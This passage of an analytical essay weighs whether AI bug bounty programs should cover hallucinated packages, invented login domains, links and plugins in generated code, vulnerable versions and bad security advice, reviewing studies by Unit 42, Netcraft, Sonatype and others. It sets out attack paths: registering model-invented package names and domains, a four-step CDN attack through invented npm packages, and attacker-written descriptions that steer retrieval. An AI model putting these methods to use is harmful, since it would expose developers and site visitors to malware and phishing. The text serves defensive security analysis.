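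Retrieval can also put the attacker's package into the prompt, since the attacker writes the description that the search reads.

Only about 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study were registered within six months, so most labels in a new copy of the list would be right. But an attacker would choose the names that matter most. *LLM Ghostbusters* recommends using a list checked for squatted packages. An older list might also avoid recent attacks, but it would lack recent legitimate packages, so training on it would teach the model not to recommend them.

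Companies could get some warning by recording the package names their models invent. If packages later appeared under those names, a company could hold them for review before adding them to a trusted list. Some would be legitimate projects that chose the same name by chance, but there would be few enough packages for people to examine.

### Which fixes would close a report

Security teams usually close a report when the reported attack no longer works. But a fix can block the attack for one hallucinated package name and leave other names open to it.

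| Fix | A report about one unregistered name | A report that an agent installs names it hasn't verified |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Makes the name less likely | Lowers the rate |
| Restricting names to a list | Closes it for the commands covered, unless the name gets onto the list | Blocks unlisted names, but not squatted ones that are listed |
| Retrieval or self-review | May make the name less likely | Usually lowers the rate, but can raise it |
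| Existence check | Stops working once someone registers the name | Leaves it open |
| Checks on age, author or downloads | May catch the package later | Lowers the risk, with false alarms |
| Approved packages only | Closes it, if the name isn't approved | Closes it for installations that must use the list |
| Reserving the name at the registry | Closes it for users of every model | Leaves it open for other names |

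The model maker would struggle to close a report by retraining the model, and to prove that the retraining had worked. If a model used to give a hallucinated package name in 5% of its answers, there is a 60% chance that ten new answers won't contain it even if nothing has changed. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 answers in a row without the name. Testing that many answers is practical for one question, but users can ask the same thing in many other ways.

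The application maker can close a report about its agent more convincingly than the model maker can. It can require every installation to pass a check outside the model, then test whether an unapproved package still gets through. This also largely answers the objection that there is no single bug to fix. A company that won't limit its users to approved packages could make the agent ask for approval before installing any others. A skipped request would then be easy to recognize as a bug, but some users would still approve the wrong package.

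## Invented web addresses and wrong security advice

Language models also invent web addresses and give bad security advice. Anyone can buy an unused domain name, so an attacker can take over an invented address much as they would an invented package. Bad advice usually gives an attacker nothing to take over. A bounty rule written for packages should therefore also cover some invented addresses, but it is less clear how it would apply to advice.

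### Domains invented for real brands

*Phantom Squatting*, published by Unit 42 on June 30, 2026, examines the domains that models invent for 913 brands in fields such as finance, health care and government. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells filters against malicious websites, and the article recommends several of the company's products.

The researchers had an AI agent study each brand's services and write a total of 685,339 questions about them. They put the questions to two unnamed small models from 2025 and collected about 2.1 million different addresses. Many of these didn't resolve, meaning they led to no working site.

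| Result | Addresses | Share of all addresses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did not resolve | 809,455 | 37% |
| Did not resolve, and nobody owned the domain | about 87,630 | 4% |
| Already flagged as malicious | 13,229 | 0.6% |
| High risk, such as parked domains | 41,313 | 1.9% |

The 37% greatly overstates the opportunity for attackers. In about half of the cases that didn't resolve, the model invented a page on a real site. In another 39.5%, it invented a subdomain, which is a prefix like `billing` in `billing.example.com`. Whoever owns `example.com` controls both its pages and its subdomains, just as the owner of an npm scope controls every package name in it.

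Unit 42 also says about 250,000 of the invented domains were open to registration. This conflicts with its other figures, because 87,630 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains. Unit 42 may have counted subdomains separately to get the larger number.

Even the 4% figure doesn't measure the chance that a user gets a dangerous answer, because the researchers wrote their questions to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. They also ignored answers that contained no address. One question asked for the administrative dashboard of a postal service's online marketplace, which few customers would need.

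Two thirds of the addresses already flagged as malicious belonged to sites that spread malware. These sites existed, so the models may have learned some of the addresses from their training data instead of inventing them.

### A domain predicted 51 days early

On February 18, 2026, Unit 42's system recorded an invented domain for a national postal service. The domain had come up in five of the six combinations of model and temperature setting, including one of the least random. On April 10, 51 days later, someone registered it and put up a copy of the postal service's site. The copy showed a made-up 4.8-star rating and offered a malicious Android app. Unit 42 noticed within hours.

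In another case, the gap was 23 days. The attacker set up a fake marketplace that collected card details, and files left on the server showed that an AI coding assistant had helped build it. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker and its own researchers both found the domain through a model's predictions, but the files don't show that the assistant suggested the address.

Criminals were adding words like "login" and "app" to brand names long before chatbots existed. One of Unit 42's cases suggests they still don't need a model to come up with such names. An attacker registered a fake business-banking domain on April 1, 2025, eleven months before the researchers' system produced the same name. One of the two models didn't come out until June 2025, so the attacker can't have got the name from it. That release date also contradicts Unit 42's statement that both models were older than all the malicious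 domains in the study.

The article describes six such cases, from a watchlist of perhaps 250,000 names. Like Churilov's study, it has no comparison list of plausible names that the models hadn't produced, so we can't tell whether the names they invented predict attacks any better than obvious guesses would. The article also doesn't show that anyone reached one of these sites through a chatbot.

The watchlist could still help defenders, who can block a domain on the day someone registers it. Unit 42 calls the underlying weakness "inherently unpatchable". That may be true of the models, but an application can check who owns a domain before it shows the link, so the weakness in the models may not be a good reason for a bounty program to reject reports.

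### Asking where to log in

An older test, reported in Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, used questions ordinary people might ask. In 2025, researchers told models from the GPT-4.1 family that they had lost a bookmark and needed a company's login page. Netcraft sells services for finding phishing sites and getting them taken down.

For 50 brands, the models gave 97 different domains. Of these, 64 belonged to the right company, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. The models gave wrong domains more often for smaller banks and credit unions than for global brands, probably because the smaller institutions appear less in training data.

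Netcraft's figures don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own, because they count each domain once, however often the models gave it. If a model gave the right domain in 98 answers and a different wrong one in each of two more, two of its three domains would be wrong, but only 2% of users would see a wrong one. Some of the 28 inactive domains also had owners already, so an attacker couldn't simply register them.

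Netcraft also found that the AI search engine Perplexity had recommended a fake Wells Fargo login page hosted on Google Sites. A criminal had already built the page, so this wasn't a hallucination, but the customer would have been in the same danger if it had been.

Newer products that search the web still produce bad links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checked the sources that ten models and research agents cited. Depending on the system, 3.0% to 13.3% of the links were hallucinated and 5.4% to 18.5% didn't work. On a separate set of questions, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's 83,736 links didn't work. The paper tested citations rather than login pages, and an attacker can use a dead link only if the domain is for sale.

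A malicious package can run code as soon as someone installs or loads it, while a fake login page has to persuade the visitor to type a password. A password manager may reveal the fraud by not filling in the saved password at an unfamiliar address. An agent that signs in on the user's behalf could remove the user's last chance to notice the fraud. Unit 42 considers such agents the most serious target, but it didn't test any.

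### Addresses inside code

When a model writes an address into a program, the people who later run the program may never see it. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) looked for such addresses in code from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1. They used 439,138 prompts based on Stack Overflow questions. The models are old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the attacks would work the same way today.

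Depending on the model, 1.7% to 3.4% of the domains and 6% to 18% of the GitHub accounts were hallucinated. A few of the available domains had once been real. GPT-4o-mini gave the expired domain of an npm package that still had 433 downloads a week, and that domain was for sale. The model's information was out of date, but an attacker could use the domain just as easily as an invented one.

Li and Gao also found invented npm packages inside links to content delivery networks, or CDNs, which serve copies of files from computers around the world. Some CDNs take files directly from npm, so a web page can load code from a package with a single line. The attack would go like this:

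1. A model writes a web page that loads a script from a nonexistent package through a CDN.
2. An attacker publishes an npm package under that name.
3. The CDN fetches the attacker's file and keeps a copy.
4. The script runs in the browser of everyone who visits the page.

Nobody installs anything, so npm's block on installation scripts doesn't help. The victims include visitors who have never used the AI product and haven't seen its warning about mistakes. The number of invented packages in these links ranged from 24 for GPT-4o-mini to 200 for one of the Llama models.

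Build plugins had the highest error rates. Many projects use an automated service to build and test their code, and the service downloads and runs whatever plugins a settings file lists. Li and Gao couldn't find 70% to 96% of the plugins that the models named. Between 15% and 35% of the GitHub accounts behind the missing plugins were open to takeover. One model put 26 plugins under the same nonexistent account, so anyone who registered that account could have controlled all of them.

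Generated code can also contact a criminal's server without any hallucination. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found malicious web addresses in 4.24% of the code that four models from 2024 wrote in response to ordinary-looking requests. Seven models from 2025 produced malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of a smaller set of 1,377 prompts. The researchers had chosen those prompts because they fooled all four older models, so the higher rates don't show that the newer models were worse.

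Attackers may plant such addresses. Netcraft described a fake service for the Solana cryptocurrency that sent payments to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it through tutorials, forum posts and dozens of GitHub repositories, and at least five developers copied the code into public projects. Some of those projects showed signs of AI coding tools, though this doesn't prove that a model supplied the address. A bounty rule limited to hallucinations wouldn't cover this attack, just as it wouldn't cover the bad names that Pandex found on company websites.

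### Versions with known holes

Models also make mistakes about real packages. Developers often specify a version number, and old versions may contain vulnerabilities that newer ones have fixed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks and asked them to state which versions they used. In 37% to 56% of the tasks where a model stated versions, at least one version had a publicly known vulnerability. One model chose a version of a cryptography library that had seven known vulnerabilities.

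In 72% to 91% of cases, depending on the model, the vulnerability had become public before the model's training data ended, so the model could have learned about it. Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but limiting their choices with outside version data helped a lot. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to model makers and providers of coding assistants, and several acknowledged it.

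A vulnerable package doesn't always make a program vulnerable, because the program may not use the faulty part. Coding agents also seem to do better on actual projects than these figures suggest. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined changes that agents and people submitted to software projects. Agents chose a package version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. Those percentages are shares of individual choices, whereas Wang and colleagues counted whole tasks, each of which could involve several packages.

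The agents' mistakes were also harder to repair. About 37% of their vulnerable choices required a major upgrade, which often breaks existing code, compared with 13% of people's.

Sometimes models invent the version number. For *From Guesswork to Grounded*, Sonatype asked GPT-5 for 36,870 upgrade recommendations, and 28% named versions that didn't exist. Installing such a version fails, and squatters can't normally exploit the error because only the people who control a package can publish new versions. However, GPT-5 also recommended two releases that had contained code for stealing cryptocurrency after attackers took over the packages. The takeover happened after the model's training data ended, so it may have guessed the version numbers. The attackers didn't need to know about its guesses, since they already controlled widely used packages.

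Following GPT-5's advice would have left 345 components less secure. Newer models invent fewer versions, but their advice isn't necessarily safer. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* reports that the rate of invented versions fell from about one in four to one in 16. Over the same period, advice to keep the current version rose from about 17% to 33% of recommendations. Most of those components had no known vulnerability, but the most cautious models would have left 800 to 900 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in place. Sonatype sells the live data it says would correct these errors.

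Unsafe settings can create a vulnerability too. In the study by Li and Gao, 0.1% to 2.2% of the generated build configurations would have let an outsider run commands by hiding them in the title of a proposed code change. An attacker could exploit this without registering anything.

### Answers to people who need help

Many people ask chatbots for security advice that has nothing to do with programming. For *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) rewrote 450 Reddit questions about problems such as scams, stolen accounts and stalking. Experts listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid, and another model scored the answers against these lists. The 18 models tested averaged 82%, but 14% of their answers scored below 65%.

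The score behind that 14% also covers tone and clarity, so the figure isn't an error rate. Some of the weak answers were dangerous, though. One model's advice on hiding from an abuser included wearing a disguise to a shop because "abusers rarely go to stores midday". Other answers correctly recommended an encrypted vault for a private file, but didn't mention that copying the file there leaves the original on the computer.

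In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 270 requests for advice that people had sent to chatbots, repeating each request ten times. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10, which the researchers call "good but improvable", on 98% of the requests, compared with 47% for Llama 4.

A model can score well on average and still contradict itself. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude Opus 4.7 said in one answer that HTTPS guarantees encryption and validates the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same default Linux file permissions in two answers, but recommended stricter settings for private data in only one. A bounty analyst trying to confirm a report about one of these answers might get the model's other answer.

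In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 made-up CVE identifiers, and it wrote believable descriptions for 97 of them. A single person judged the descriptions, so the exact number doesn't mean much. The researchers supplied the false identifiers themselves, and an outsider can't simply claim a CVE number the way a squatter claims a package name.

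### Which errors fit a rule for packages

The table compares these errors on four points that matter for a bounty program.

| Error | Can an attacker prepare for it? | Is the victim unaware? | Does the product act on it? | Can one report be verified and closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented package | Yes, by registering the name | Usually | Yes, if an agent installs it | Yes, if the report concerns a missing check in an agent |
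| Invented login domain | Yes, by buying the domain | Yes, if the fake site is convincing | A chatbot only displays it; an agent could open it | Yes for one domain, but others remain |
| Link or plugin in generated code | Yes, if the domain, account or package name is free | Usually, and so are visitors to the finished site | Yes, if an assistant saves it in a project or an agent runs it | Yes, if the product can check addresses before saving them |
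| Vulnerable version or setting | Yes, by exploiting the vulnerability, with nothing to register | Usually | Yes, if an agent adds it to a project | Often, because a tool can check for known vulnerabilities |
| Wrong advice in a chat | Rarely | Usually | No | Rarely, because experts must judge it and answers vary |

The package rule fits links and plugins in code well. An assistant that saves an unchecked CDN link is much like one that adds an invented name to a project's package list, and the company can make it check links first. If an agent also runs a build that downloads an invented plugin, the case is as strong as it is for an agent that installs an invented package.

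Ordinary advice in a chat falls outside the rule, even when it could cause severe harm. Telling someone to hide in a shop from an abuser could endanger them more than most malware would. But the abuser hasn't gained control of anything through the model's mistake, and the company has no failed security check to repair. A company could still reasonably pay for the report through a safety program.

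Wrong login addresses from a chatbot are harder to classify. They involve an attacker and an unsuspecting victim, but the product only displays text, as it does when it recommends an invented package. A brand can protect users of every model by buying a domain that models often invent, but Netcraft considers it impractical to buy every variation. A chatbot could instead take login addresses from a verified list, and a wrong address would then show that this check had failed.

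Package versions with known vulnerabilities are also a borderline case. An agent may add one without the user's knowledge, and a public CVE identifier makes the report easy to confirm. But the attacker exploits a flaw in someone else's package, and could do the same if a person had chosen that version. A company could reasonably treat the agent's choice as poor programming unless it had promised that the agent would check for known vulnerabilities.

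*YUL* (2026) describes a tool that makes such a check. It looks up each package a coding agent wants to use and blocks any version except the latest, which a written instruction to the agent can't guarantee. This rule would keep many old vulnerabilities out of new projects. But an agent that always followed it could still install malware, because the latest version might be a malicious release that an attacker had just published through a stolen account.
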